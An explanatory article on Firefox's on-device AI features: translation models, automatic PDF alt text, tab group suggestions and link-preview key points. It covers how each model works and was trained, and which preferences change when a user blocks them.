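Mozilla's 2022 article compares a teacher model and its student on translation from English into Portuguese. The test text was Flores, a set of sentences that Facebook researchers published with professional translations in about a hundred languages.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 798 MB | 17 MB |
| Weights | 192.75 million | 15.7 million |
| Time to translate the test set on one processor core | 631 seconds | 17.9 seconds |
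| Quality (BLEU) | 52.5 | 50.7 |

The student model is 47 times smaller because it has about a twelfth as many weights and each takes up a quarter of the space. It is about 35 times faster based on the times in the table, though the article gives the figure as 37.

BLEU measures how much the wording of a translation overlaps with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. A loss of 1.8 points is small for such a large saving. However, a good translation scores badly on BLEU if it uses different words from the human translator's. Mozilla's *firefox translations models*, the page for its collection of models, therefore also gives scores from COMET, a model trained on human ratings to compare translations by meaning. The page compares Firefox's models with services from Google and Microsoft and with several open models.

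In 2022 Mozilla wrote that some of its models matched or beat the cloud services, which implies that others didn't. Portuguese is also a favourable case, because so much translated text exists for it. Translation quality is probably worse for Icelandic or Kannada.

These figures are more than four years old, and the models have changed. Mozilla now has "tiny" models, which are the fastest, and "base" models, which are larger and slower but translate better. *TranslateLocally* (2021) describes a desktop program that uses Bergamot's small models, which take up about 15 MB for each direction. The German reader's two models would therefore take up around 30 MB, or more if either is a base model.

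GreenNLP's *Compact translation models* reports times for a similar range of models outside Firefox. The tiny model translated 48,000 words in 6.2 seconds, and the base model took 46 seconds. The base model's speed of about a thousand words a second is enough for a long article, though an older laptop running the engine inside a browser will take longer.

### The translation setting

The translation menu probably lacks an Enabled option because users already opt in to downloading and using the files when they click Translate.

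Mozilla's help has been confusing about this. In May 2026, its support page listed an Enabled option and said it makes Firefox translate pages automatically. Further down, the same page said to choose Available for translation, and a June version of Mozilla's *Firefox Translations* gave the same advice for fixing problems.

The April 2026 code, which is later than version 148, contains an operation for enabling translation, but it changes only the two preferences that blocking changes, and neither makes translation automatic. Users turn on automatic translation through a separate setting, by opening the translation panel, clicking the cog and choosing to always translate a particular language.

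When a user blocks translation, Firefox deletes language files, including any the user installed in advance through Firefox's language settings. In the April code, resetting translation to Available also deletes the files, but they are usually already gone because the menu only offers the reset after the user has blocked translation.

Turning translation off by changing browser.translations.enable in about:config leaves the translation files on the computer. If the user then chooses Available in AI controls, Firefox turns translation back on and deletes those files, so the next translation will need an internet connection.

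### Blocking translation, or keeping only translation

Blocking translation removes the panel, the toolbar button and the menu items for translating a page or a selection. It presumably stops language detection too. The blocking routine in the April code doesn't erase the user's lists of languages to always or never translate, so if the user later allows translation again, Firefox should go back to automatically translating pages in the "always" languages.

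Blocking is more than most people need if they are only tired of the panel. They can click the cog and turn off "Always offer to translate", which stops the panel from opening by itself but keeps the button.

When the Block AI enhancements switch removes page translation, Firefox has no separate, older translator without AI to use instead. A user named Elizabeth asked about one on Mozilla's support forum after the switch removed page translation for her. She correctly pointed out that web translation is older than large language models. Firefox's translator comes from that earlier line of work, but the switch still blocks it.

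People who block translation to protect their privacy may end up with less privacy, because the obvious substitute is a translation website or extension that sends the text to a company's servers. Bergamot was meant to make this unnecessary.

People like Elizabeth are better off leaving the switch on and setting translation to Available. Firefox will then detect languages, offer translations and download language files from Mozilla as before. On a managed computer the menu may be locked, since administrators can control translation with the TranslateEnabled policy.

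## Image descriptions in PDFs

Screen readers rely on alt text to describe images, but images often have none. Mozilla's *Experimenting with local alt text generation in Firefox Nightly* (2024) cites a 2022 finding that nearly half of images on the web lacked alt text. GitHub's *Your alt text passes automated checks. That doesn’t mean it’s any good* cites a lower figure from 2026, when the accessibility organisation WebAIM found that 16.2% of images across the top million home pages had no alt text. The two figures may cover different kinds of pages, and neither covers PDFs.

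In Mozilla's 2023 bug report *Images imported to PDFs are not tagged*, a tester found that images added to a PDF in Firefox had no alt text, so screen readers missed them. Mozilla later let users write descriptions, and in 2024 it added automatic suggestions in Firefox 130.

### From an added image to a description

To get suggested alt text for a photograph added to a PDF in Firefox, a user first has to set "Image alt text in Firefox PDF viewer" to Enabled in AI controls. The Debian operating system's copy of *PdfJsOverridePrefs.js*, one of Firefox's settings files, shows that both the suggestions and the model download are off by default in version 148.

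Mozilla's *Add alt text to images in your PDFs using Firefox* and the 2024 article describe the rest:

1. The user clicks the image icon at the top of the PDF viewer, selects Add image and chooses a file.
2. Firefox opens an alt text editor and passes the image's pixels to the on-device model. The first time, Firefox may have to download the model, which can take a few minutes on a slow connection. After that, a description takes a few seconds.
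3. The suggested sentence appears in a text box, with a note below it that the alt text "was created automatically".
4. The user corrects the sentence and clicks Save.

If the user clicks Not Now, Firefox discards their edits but still adds the original automatic text to the image. It also shows a Review alt text button and marks the image with an alert that doesn't appear in print.

People who read the PDF elsewhere also get a warning. An unedited description begins with "Created automatically:", so someone using a screen reader can decide whether to trust it or skip it. The warning disappears once the user edits the text. That is reasonable if the user has checked the whole sentence, but the warning also seems to disappear if they fix one word and miss a larger mistake.

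The image never leaves the computer, and Mozilla doesn't use it for training. The description becomes part of the PDF, so anyone who receives the file can read it.

In August 2026, Mozilla still called the feature experimental on its help page and said it was reaching users gradually. Mozilla also said there that remote improvements must be on, a requirement it hadn't listed in February. Firefox's mobile version can't edit PDFs, so the feature doesn't apply there.

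### Which images Firefox describes

Mozilla's descriptions of the feature differ. Its launch post for AI controls says the feature adds descriptions "to images in PDF pages", which sounds as if Firefox describes the images in any PDF a person opens. Its support article on the controls says Firefox suggests alt text "when you add an image to a PDF".

The support article is right that Firefox describes only images the user adds to a PDF. In 2024, Mozilla said it wanted to eventually describe images already in a PDF, except those that contain only text, such as the pages of a scanned book. It also hoped to describe images on ordinary web pages for people who use screen readers. The August 2026 help page still covers only images that the user adds.

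A blind person who opens a colleague's PDF benefits from the feature only if the colleague added the charts in Firefox with the feature on. The reader's own setting in AI controls makes no difference. Fishman's example of a blind person who is against AI but needs the image descriptions therefore fits Mozilla's plans better than the present feature. The example does apply now to a blind person who adds images to PDFs and wants a first draft of the alt text.

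### How the model turns pixels into a sentence

The model, DistilViT, has an encoder and a decoder like the translation models, but its encoder processes an image instead of a sentence.

The encoder is vit-base-patch16-224-in21k, a Vision Transformer (ViT) that Google had already trained on millions of labelled images. It takes a 224 by 224 pixel image and cuts it into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each square into a list of numbers and applies attention across the squares, so that a patch of brown fur next to an ear and a collar comes to represent part of a dog.

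The decoder is DistilGPT-2, a smaller version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It writes the description one token at a time, as a translation decoder does. According to Mozilla's *Help us improve our alt text generation model*, a stop list of about 800 words keeps profanity out of the description.

GPT-2, the model's decoder, was not designed to process images. In *All I Want for Christmas is a Better Alt Text*, Ziade (2025) explains that the software joining it to the image encoder had to add new layers to GPT-2 so that it could use the encoder's output. These layers start out untrained and need many examples, which Ziade, the Mozilla engineer who built the model, hadn't fully appreciated when choosing GPT-2.

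DistilViT has about 182 million weights. At 32 bits each, they occupy 730 MB, according to Mozilla's *distilvit* page on Hugging Face. Quantizing them to 8 bits shrinks the model to about 180 MB. In Mozilla's file list, the decoder alone shrinks from 387 MB to 99.8 MB. The quantized model is small compared with a chatbot's, but around ten times the size of the 17 MB translation model in Mozilla's Portuguese test.

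### What the model learned from

Mozilla first trained DistilViT on two public collections of photographs with human-written captions. COCO has more than 120,000 images, mostly of everyday objects and scenes, and Flickr30k has about 30,000 photos from Flickr. Mozilla's training code can also use a third collection, TextCaps.

The human captions were flawed training data. For example, annotators almost always described a person on a skateboard as a man, and a model trained on their captions would learn to do the same. Some captions used outdated or insulting terms, and *Building the Model Behind PDF.js Alt Text* (Ziade, 2025) also mentions fatphobic language.

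Mozilla replaced the captions with shorter, neutral ones generated by GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. Shorter captions suit both a small model and alt text, since someone listening to a long description can't skim it. Although Firefox's model runs without a cloud service, much of its training text came from one.

The photographs were also unbalanced, with too many cats and too few pictures of transport. Mozilla added images from Pexels, a free stock photo site, to correct this. Ziade also built a small app that let people correct the model's descriptions of random images, and used the corrections in later rounds of training.

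### Measurements and known errors

Mozilla has published much less about the quality of these descriptions than about its translations. In two 2024 articles, it gives the model's size and says that models of this kind need a couple of seconds on a laptop, but it reports no accuracy score. The main comparison uses a single photograph of people around a birthday cake, so it gives very little indication of how often the model is wrong. Mozilla says Firefox's model captured what mattered. A slightly larger model of the same type misread the position of the hands, and both were less accurate than the human caption. GPT-4o, prompted for one sentence, also included the office and a smiling woman in the background.

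Testers found worse mistakes in August 2024, in early copies of Firefox 130 and 131. In a bug report, ppop, in *[Experiment] The Alt Text generation AI significantly misidentifies some images*, listed several:

- The model described dice as balloons with ribbons.
- It gave three different wrong descriptions of the same driver's license, including "a display of a map with various people in the background".
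- It took a technical drawing for a television reflecting people washing clothes.

These results are more than two years old, but the pattern makes sense. COCO and Flickr30k consist mainly of ordinary photographs, which look nothing like a license or a technical drawing. Shrinking an image to 224 by 224 pixels also makes small print unreadable. People probably add a lot of scans, diagrams and documents to PDFs, so the model may be weakest on the images it is most often used to describe there.

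Mozilla opened a page on its bug tracker, asafko, in *[meta] Defects in automatically generated alt text*, to collect such errors and invited users to attach their own reports. By March 2026 the page had been inactive for a year and had received an automatic message about whether to close it. It is more likely that few people used the feature or knew where to complain than that the descriptions improved.

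### The model in use in 2026

Firefox still appears to use DistilViT. In a March 2026 copy of the source code, the 8-bit version is the default model for describing images. This isn't conclusive, because Mozilla can switch to a different model or a newer revision without updating Firefox itself.

In December 2025 Ziade described a possible successor that feeds the numbers representing the image to the language model once, at the start, as if they were the opening words of the text. This removes the extra layers in the decoder. Training changes only about 2.2 million of the new model's roughly 221 million weights and runs about five times faster.

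In early experiments on the same training data, the two designs differed by 1 to 2 percent in CLIP score, which uses another AI model to rate how well a description fits an image. So the new design makes training easier but hasn't yet made the alt text better. Ziade hoped to improve on DistilViT with better training data, but didn't say whether or when Firefox would adopt the new model.

### Why only English versions have it

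In Mozilla's April 2026 code, which is later than version 148, Firefox allows the feature only if the language code for its menus begins with "en". This includes British, Canadian and American English. The country and the PDF's language don't matter. Someone who uses Firefox in English and adds a photograph to a French PDF can get a suggested description, but it will be in English.

The model is limited to English because its training captions were in English. In September 2025, Ziade still listed support for other languages as work to be done. Suggestions in French or German would require either retraining the model or translating its output, and translation could add errors.

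### What blocking changes

Three older preferences control the suggestions. The table shows how Mozilla's April code sets them for each choice in AI controls. Where the code resets a preference, the table gives version 148's default. The last row is a preference for the alt text editor, and none of the choices changes it.

| Preference | Available | Enabled | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| pdfjs.enableAltText | true | true | false |
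| pdfjs.enableGuessAltText | false | true | false |
| pdfjs.enableAltTextModelDownload | false | true | false |
| pdfjs.enableUpdatedAddImage | unchanged (true by default) | unchanged | unchanged |

Available and Blocked differ by only one preference, pdfjs.enableAltText. In 2024, *Load the image-to-text model when opening the pdf viewer*, by calixte, proposed downloading the model as soon as somebody opened a PDF if that preference was true. Version 148 has the preference on by default, but the separate one for downloads is off, which presumably prevents the automatic download.

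The suggestions also require browser.ml.enable to be true. Someone who set it to false while following an older guide will have to change it back in about:config, because choosing Enabled in AI controls doesn't reset it.

People who only find the suggestions annoying can leave the feature unblocked and turn off "Create alt text automatically" in the editor, or open "Image alt text settings" from the PDF viewer's menu, where they can also delete the model.

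### Writing alt text by hand after a block

A comment in the April code describes pdfjs.enableAltText as turning on alt text "regardless of method". If this were accurate, blocking an AI feature would also stop people from writing their own image descriptions. The switch would do this even in a German copy of Firefox, which never offered the AI suggestions.

The comment is probably too broad. The preference began as a control for the AI alone. In *Add enableAltText variable to pdfjs Nimbus feature*, asafko asked for one that would "enable alt text generation". The form for typing a description depends on pdfjs.enableUpdatedAddImage, which asafko requested separately in *Add enableUpdatedAddImage variable to pdfjs Nimbus feature*.

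Tests from 2024 also suggest this. According to a comment in a bug report by rdoghi, *The "This Alt text was created automatically" label is displayed*, when pdfjs.enableAltText and browser.ml.enable were both off, the editor still appeared when a user added an image, but it wrongly included the AI toggle and the note about automatic text. In a related report, *Flipping enableUpdatedAddImage pref also makes "Create alt text automatically" toggle visible*, asafko wrote that the editor should open without the toggle when the AI is unavailable. Mozilla fixed both problems that year by hiding the AI parts and keeping the editor.

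In *How do I turn off the Alt Text warning on images* (2026), Jacobs describes adding pictures of ticks to a personal checklist, which Firefox covered with grey warnings about missing alt text until the document was hard to see. Setting pdfjs.enableAltText to false didn't remove the warnings, but turning off pdfjs.enableUpdatedAddImage and restarting Firefox did.

Blocking almost certainly leaves the button and form for hand-written alt text in place, so it won't help people like Jacobs, who complained about the reminders and not the AI. Nobody in these reports tested the Blocked setting itself in version 148, but the block doesn't change the preference that controls the form.

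### The accessibility cost

A user who already writes good alt text loses nothing by blocking the feature. Blocking matters when a user would accept a suggestion but won't write a description from scratch. With the feature on, clicking Not Now still leaves a labelled description in the PDF. With it blocked, the same click leaves the image without alt text for later readers, who had no say in the setting.

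How much that reader loses depends on the image. A rough description of a holiday photograph is usually better than none. Describing a driver's license as a map is arguably worse than not describing it, because a blind reader may have no way to notice the mistake, and the "Created automatically" label indicates only that there might be one.

Users can make image descriptions an exception to the switch, unless an administrator has locked pdfjs.enableAltText.

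## Tab group suggestions

A tab group is a set of open tabs collected under a coloured label in Firefox's tab bar. Mozilla added groups in early 2025. They had been the most requested feature ever on Mozilla Connect, its site for user suggestions, according to Mozilla's *Under the hood* (2025). Users can group tabs without AI. The setting in AI controls covers only Firefox's suggestions for a group's name and for other tabs from the same window to add to it.

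Each kind of suggestion has its own on-device model. The naming model writes a short text. The embedding model only helps measure how similar two tab titles are, and a short formula then decides which tabs to suggest. The embedding model's role fits Mozilla's definition of generative AI rather loosely.

### Asking for suggestions

According to Mozilla's *How to use AI-enhanced tab groups*, the user creates a group by dragging one tab onto another, or by right-clicking a tab and selecting Add Tab to New Group. Right-clicking the group's name later opens a panel, which includes a "Suggest more of my tabs" button if Firefox has any to suggest. The user can keep or reject the suggested name and each suggested tab.

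Firefox downloads the two models when the user first runs the feature, after opting in. The naming model takes about 10 to 15 seconds to download, according to instructions for early testers in Mozilla's *[meta] Implement Smart Tab Groups*.

According to the same page, Mozilla's accessibility team tested the feature in Firefox 139 and found three faults serious enough to keep some disabled people from using it. For example, the checkboxes beside the suggested tabs had no labels that a screen reader could read.

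Firefox offers the suggestions only if its menus are in English, as with image descriptions, but the pages can be in any language. Mozilla trained the naming model on English, so the name it suggests for a group of French pages will probably be worse than one for English pages.

### How Firefox suggests a name

Mozilla interviewed users at the start of the project and found that their tab group names were usually one or two words long. Some were general, such as "Shopping" or "Travel", but more than half were specific, such as the name of a video game, a friend or a town.

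Firefox first prepares a digest of the group for the model. It finds keywords with a version of TF-IDF, an old method for finding words that distinguish one text from others. A word scores highly if it is common in the group's titles and rare in the titles of other tabs. "Google" might appear in half the tabs in a window, which makes it less useful for describing one group than a word like "puppy" that appears only in that group.

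The digest combines the three best keywords with the titles of three pages picked at random. Mozilla's *Model Card for Smart-Tab-Topic* gives an example with the keywords "dogs,food,pets" and three titles, including "Dog Food - Shopping". The model uses the digest to write a name of one to three words.

Mozilla's April 2026 code, which is newer than version 148, does this slightly differently. It takes the keywords from the group's first three titles and gives the model up to ten titles. The model card allows for only three titles, so the extra ones may not help. If the group has only one tab, Firefox leaves out the keywords.

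Firefox then cuts the name off at the first repeated word, because the model sometimes repeats words. It also discards two answers: "None", which the model can give when it is uncertain, and "Adult Content".

Firefox names some groups without using the model. If the group contains only a page of results from a search that began in Firefox's own search box, Firefox takes the search terms from the page's title, capitalises them and uses them as the name, provided they are no longer than 26 characters. A search for "dog food" becomes "Dog Food".

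Mozilla's performance test for the feature, also from April 2026, includes some names that the model gives to single pages:

| Page title | Name |
|---|---|
| The Best Trail Running Shoes | Trail Running Shoes |
| Top Web Sites Across the Web | Web Sites |
| Smart Tab Groups - Usability Testing Script | Usability |
| Tutorials/Setting up a server Wiki | Linux Tutorials |

The last title doesn't mention Linux. Many servers run Linux, so the name is a plausible guess, but a person setting up a Windows server would have to correct it. The test checks for exactly these names, so it can detect a change in the model's output but not a wrong name.

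### Training the naming model

The naming model is an encoder-decoder network, like the translation models. Mozilla started with flan-t5-base, a language model from Google, and trained it further on more than 10,000 examples of tabs and matching names.

Mozilla didn't want to train on anyone's real browsing, so it had OpenAI's GPT-4 make up pages that 50 invented users might open for various tasks. It also added real page titles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. GPT-4 then suggested short names for groups of these pages. Mozilla's staff corrected about the first 300 names by hand and included them as examples when asking for the rest. Before training, Mozilla also removed less important words from the names, which left most of them with a single word.

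This protects users' privacy, but it's unclear how closely the invented users resemble real ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because Mozilla has published the training code but not the data. The interviews also suggest a problem that better data wouldn't fix, which is that page titles don't always contain the name a user would give the group. The name of a game or a town usually appears in the titles, but if somebody groups train times and restaurants for a visit to a friend, the friend's name probably doesn't.

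The first version of the model took up 1 GB. Mozilla shrank it to 57 MB in three ways:

- It used the large model as a teacher for a much smaller one, t5-efficient-tiny.
- Midway through that training, it removed two layers from the small model's encoder and two from its decoder.
- It quantized the weights from 32 bits to 8.

The student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. If the teacher gives "Travel" 60% and "Trips" 30%, the student learns that both are reasonable, which it couldn't learn from the finished name alone. This differs a little from Mozilla's method for translation, where the student learns from the teacher's finished sentences.

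Mozilla describes the loss of accuracy as modest but doesn't put a number on it.

### From titles to embeddings

Firefox suggests tabs using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so Firefox can identify "Cheap flights to Rome" and "Hotels near the Colosseum" as related even though they don't share a word.

Mozilla's model card for the embedding model, *SentenceTransformer based on sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, describes a small network with 22.7 million weights. The network applies attention to a tab title's tokens and averages the results into a list of 384 numbers. The file list in Mozilla's *smart-tab-embedding* gives the model's size as 90.9 MB before quantization. With 8-bit weights it should be around 23 MB, so downloading both models takes about 80 MB.

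Mozilla trained the model further on 49,800 pairs of page titles, each scored by how related the two titles are. A TripAdvisor page and a Docker Hub page, from a site for programmers, scored 0. Training adjusted the model's weights to bring the similarity of each pair's embeddings close to that score. *Under the hood* lists a specially trained model as future work, so Firefox may have started using it only after Mozilla wrote the post.

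Titles often end with the name of the website, which could make two unrelated pages from one site look alike. The April code therefore drops the last part of a title if it follows a dash or a vertical bar and is short enough. For example, "The very best lasagna recipe | Allrecipes" becomes "The very best lasagna recipe".

Firefox compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

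The top half multiplies each number in *a* by the number in the same position in *b* and adds up the 384 products. The bottom half treats the two lists as arrows in space and divides by their lengths, so that only their directions count. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. The lowest possible result is −1.

### Turning similarity into a yes or no

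Firefox needs a rule for when tabs are similar enough to suggest grouping them, and it has other information besides their titles. Logistic regression is a standard way to combine several inputs into one decision. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Developers find the weights by fitting the formula to examples with known answers.

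The April code works through these steps:

1. Firefox takes up to three tabs from the group to compare with. It sets aside pinned tabs, empty new tabs and tabs in other groups, and treats the rest as candidates.
2. For each candidate, it calculates the cosine similarity with each of the group's tabs and keeps the highest. It rescales this to run from 0 to 1, which gives the title score *t*.
3. If the group has a name, Firefox compares the name with the candidate's title in the same way, which gives the name score *g*.
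4. It works out what fraction of the group's tabs come from the same site as the candidate, which gives the site score *d*.
5. It puts the three scores into the formula below and suggests the candidate if the result, *p*, reaches a threshold.

p = σ(w₁g + w₂t + w₃d + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Mozilla fitted one set of weights for named groups and another for unnamed ones. The table shows the weights rounded to three decimal places.

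| | Group with a name | Group without a name |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the name score, w₁ | 0.102 | not used |
| Weight of the title score, w₂ | 0.549 | 0.925 |
| Weight of the site score, w₃ | 0.349 | 0.075 |
| Constant, c | −0.074 | −2.586 |
| Threshold for p | 0.59 | 0.123 |

The value *p* isn't a probability in the everyday sense, although Mozilla calls it one. For a named group, it always falls between about 0.48 and 0.72, because the weights in each column add up to 1 and the scores can't exceed 1. It matters only whether *p* is above or below the threshold.

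### An invented example with three tabs

Suppose a user has a group named "Lisbon" with one tab in it, a Lisbon guide on a travel website. Three other tabs are open. The titles and similarities are invented, but the weights are Mozilla's.

| Open tab | Name similarity → g | Title similarity → t | d | p | Suggested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon tram tickets, on another site | 0.58 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.81 | 0 | 0.61 | Yes |
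| A weekend in Oslo, on the same travel site | 0.20 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.65 | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| How to descale a kettle, on another site | 0.02 → 0.51 | 0.04 → 0.52 | 0 | 0.57 | No |

For the tram tickets, the sum is 0.102 × 0.79 + 0.549 × 0.81 + 0.349 × 0 − 0.074, or about 0.45. The sigmoid turns this into 0.61, just above the threshold of 0.59.

The Oslo page ranks above the tram ticket page, although it is about the wrong city. In a named group, the site score is weighted so heavily that a candidate from the same site as the group's only tab passes even if both of its cosine similarities are 0. A user who names a group containing one English Wikipedia article could therefore see other open Wikipedia articles among the suggestions, whatever their subject.

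A candidate tab's site matters much less when the group has no name. A tab from another site needs a title similarity of about 0.34, and one from the same site still needs about 0.18.

These consequences were worked out from the arithmetic, not observed in a running browser. They may be partly deliberate. Mozilla found that some people group tabs by site, for example to keep their work documents together, while others group by task or separate work from personal tabs. Firefox treats docs.google.com and mail.google.com as different sites, which helps people who want their documents in one group. But one set of weights can't suit everybody, and a user planning a trip would probably prefer the tram tickets first.

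### Logistic regression against clustering

Mozilla first tried clustering, which sorts all the tabs into groups at once. In k-means clustering, the program chooses a number of groups, *k*, and places a centre for each among the embeddings. It assigns every tab to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tabs, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. Another method, DBSCAN, groups embeddings that are densely packed and leaves out isolated ones.

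Clustering treats a tab as a single point, so it has no natural way to weight the title, the group's name and the site differently. Mozilla switched to logistic regression when it found that weighting them differently improved the results.

For accuracy, Mozilla compared logistic regression with DBSCAN on three measures. Precision is the share of suggested tabs that really belong in the group. Recall is the share of the tabs that belong which the method finds. The F1 score combines the two:

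F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mozilla reports an 18% improvement over its clustering baseline but doesn't say what it measured. It used browsing data that an OpenAI model generated for invented users, so results with real tabs might differ.

Mozilla found that logistic regression was faster than k-means. It cut the 99th-percentile running time, the time that all but the slowest 1% of runs stay within, by 33%.

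The slowest runs matter because, although the median user of the feature has only about 25 tabs open, a few have thousands. K-means also has to find a good value for *k* by trial. With 25 tabs, the version in the April code tries every value from 2 to 6 three times, which makes 15 rounds of clustering. Logistic regression only has to compare each candidate with at most three tabs.

Mozilla's *Under the hood* doesn't include an accuracy comparison with k-means, so the 18% and the 33% don't come from the same comparison. Logistic regression was probably still the right choice, since it is simpler, faster, and can use the site as a clue.

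The April code also has a third method, nearest neighbour, which suggests any tab whose cosine similarity to one of the group's tabs passes a threshold. A copy of the code that Mozilla dates to February 2025 had only nearest neighbour and k-means. The preference browser.tabs.groups.smart.suggestOtherTabsMethod selects the method, and Firefox uses nearest neighbour if the preference isn't set to one of the others. Given Mozilla's post, it is presumably set to logistic regression.

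Mozilla's performance test runs both methods on the same tabs for a group named "Travel Planning". Nearest neighbour suggests five tabs. Logistic regression suggests only three of those, leaving out a research article on travel restrictions and COVID-19 and a page of hotel deals from Expedia. Dropping the article seems right, but a person planning a trip might well want the hotels. This one made-up example doesn't show which method is better overall, but it shows how a stricter method can gain precision and lose recall.

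### Limits

Firefox handles at most 300 tabs at a time and suggests at most ten. Mozilla set the 300-tab limit to keep the process that runs the model from crashing. Tabs in other groups count toward the 300, even though Firefox won't suggest them. Someone with a thousand tabs therefore gets suggestions from only part of the window, which may not include the tabs they want.

Mozilla wants to raise the F1 score. One idea is to consider when the user opened each tab, because people tend to group tabs that they opened around the same time. The current formula doesn't use opening times or the content of the page. According to Mozilla's support page, the model reads tabs' titles and descriptions, but by default the April code uses only the titles, along with the web addresses for the site score.

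The feature adds tabs to one group at a time. Sorting a whole window's tabs into groups requires a separate Smart Window feature, which was off by default in a copy of Mozilla's code from August 2026.

### What Firefox reports to Mozilla

The titles and addresses stay on the computer, but Firefox records usage statistics. When the user saves or cancels a suggested name, it records the length of that name, the length of the user's own, and how many letters would have to change to turn one into the other, but not the names themselves. For suggested tabs, it counts how many the user accepted and removed, and how many tabs were in the window and the group.

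These numbers could show how often real people accept the suggestions, which the made-up test data can't. *Under the hood* doesn't include any of them.

### What blocking removes

Blocking turns off both kinds of suggestion and deletes both models. Users can't block just one kind in AI controls, but they can type a different name if they dislike the suggested one.

In the April code, the blocking routine sets three preferences to false: browser.tabs.groups.smart.enabled, browser.tabs.groups.smart.userEnabled and browser.tabs.groups.smart.optin. An automated Mozilla test, in place by March 2026, checks that all three are false and that both models have been removed.

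Users can still group tabs by hand after blocking AI enhancements. Manual grouping depends on a separate preference, browser.tabs.groups.enabled, which the blocking routine doesn't change. The menu for changing a group's colour, opening a new tab in it or ungrouping its tabs was already in Mozilla's code in November 2024. The routine doesn't change existing groups either, so a name the user accepted earlier should stay.

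The preference names are similar, so people who prefer about:config can easily change the wrong one. Setting browser.tabs.groups.enabled to false turns off tab groups altogether, which is more than most people who object to the AI would want.

Changing the right preference by hand hasn't always worked either. A user on Mozilla's support forum followed online instructions for turning off the suggestions, but reported that Firefox turned the preference back on at every restart (*browser.tabs.groups.smart.enabled, but not other config settings, resets to "true"*). A block in AI controls should still work despite this fault, because it sets both browser.tabs.groups.smart.enabled and browser.tabs.groups.smart.userEnabled to false, and Firefox hides the suggestions if either is false.

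## Key points in link previews

A link preview is a small card that shows a linked page's title, picture and description, and often an estimated reading time, before the user opens the link. Firefox copies the title, picture and description from the page, and none of this uses AI. The card can also include optional key points, which are up to three short sentences that an on-device model writes about the page.

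In Mozilla's April 2026 code, which is later than version 148, blocking "Key points in link previews" in AI controls also turns off the preview card, even though the feature's name implies that the card would stay.

### From a long press to a card

Suppose a reader finds a link to an article about an island ferry. The steps below come from the April code and from *Exploring on-device AI link previews in Firefox*, a technical post Mozilla published while the feature was still an experiment.

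1. The reader holds the main mouse button down on the link for about a second. Releasing the button or dragging the link before then cancels the preview. Right-clicking the link and choosing Preview Link also works.
2. Firefox requests the page from its site, without sending cookies, the pieces of data by which a site recognises a returning visitor. It reads the page's code but doesn't run any scripts in it.
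3. Firefox looks for the title, description and picture in the page's Open Graph tags, which site owners add to control how a link looks on social media.
4. It extracts the article's text with the same tools as Reader View, Firefox's uncluttered reading mode, and estimates the reading time.
5. The card opens near the mouse pointer. If the reader has opted in to key points, Firefox starts generating them.

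Firefox invites users who haven't opted in to key points to turn them on, which annoyed many people who had only held the mouse button down too long.

Firefox sends no cookies when it fetches a page for a preview, so it can't preview pages behind a login. One tester who was already logged in to Yahoo's webmail got a card with advice to log in to Yahoo.

In *Link Previews SUMO Article (MacOS)*, laustin told Mozilla's support writers that Firefox also shows a card without key points for sensitive content, paywalled articles and pages that Reader View can't handle.

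### Which sentences the model gets

The model doesn't get the whole article. In Mozilla's April code, Firefox removes emoji, splits the text into sentences and keeps only those with at least 14 characters, at least five words and a punctuation mark at the end. By default, it passes on the first six that qualify. An invented version of the ferry article shows how this works:

| Text on the page | Kept? | Reason |
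|---|---|---|
| Photo: Harbour Museum | No | Three words, no closing punctuation |
| The island ferry will sail again this summer. | Yes | Meets all three conditions |
| Why now? | No | Too short |
| What it will cost | No | Four words, no closing punctuation |
| Dr. Lee, who runs the harbour, expects 400 passengers a day. | Yes | Firefox knows that "Dr." doesn't end a sentence |

The rules remove captions and subheadings, which would otherwise take up some of the six places. They also remove most lists, so the model gets little from a recipe's ingredients or a table of specifications. If the ferry article first gives the sailing date in its ninth full sentence, the date never reaches the model.

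Firefox recognises "Dr." from a list of abbreviations, which also includes "May." and "No." It therefore counts a sentence that ends with "in May." and the one after it as a single sentence. This does little harm, since the model only gets slightly more text.

Mozilla can change the number of sentences and the instruction to the model remotely, without a new version of Firefox.

### How the model writes the points

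Firefox gives the model the selected sentences and an instruction to rewrite them, "focusing on the main key point in at most three very short sentences". The model then writes its answer one token at a time, as the translation decoder does.

Firefox limits the answer to roughly the length of the input. It estimates the number of tokens by dividing the character count by 3.5, so a 900-character input allows 258 tokens.

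It also stops the model from starting new lines. At each step, the model gives every possible token *i* a score, *zᵢ*, and the engine turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Firefox adds minus infinity to the scores of more than a hundred tokens that contain line breaks. Their probability becomes 0, so the model can never choose them. This probably discourages it from writing lists or headings. An early tester had complained of raw formatting marks in the key points.

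Firefox shows each sentence of the key points once the model has begun the next one. It can check sentences against a list of blocked words, and if a sentence contains one, Firefox drops that sentence and stops. It seems not to check the last sentence if the model finishes on its own, because no later sentence follows.

### The model

The model is SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model from Hugging Face. It has about 360 million weights, which Firefox stores as 8-bit numbers. Mozilla said the download was 369 MB, about twice the size of the image description model.

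Mozilla named SmolLM2-360M as the feature's model in its 2025 post, and it was still the default in April 2026. Some users may have a different model. Mozilla can change the feature's preferences for chosen groups through Nimbus, its system for remote tests and gradual rollouts. One of those preferences, browser.ml.linkPreview.config, can replace the model, and users can also edit it in about:config.

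Several people asked Mozilla what the model was trained on. In the thread under itskaren's post, *Try out Link Previews in Firefox Labs 138 and share your feedback*, a Mozilla employee answered that the training text was mostly synthetic and educational and not scraped from the web. This is only partly reassuring, because the employee also mentioned filtered educational pages and, as another user replied, the synthetic text came from a model that had presumably learned from scraped pages. The employee also linked to an article about SmolLM, the predecessor of the model in Firefox.

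In Mozilla's early testing, most people got the first key point within four seconds and each additional one within another second. Older computers can be far slower. One tester waited about three minutes for two points. To save memory, Firefox generates key points for only one preview at a time.

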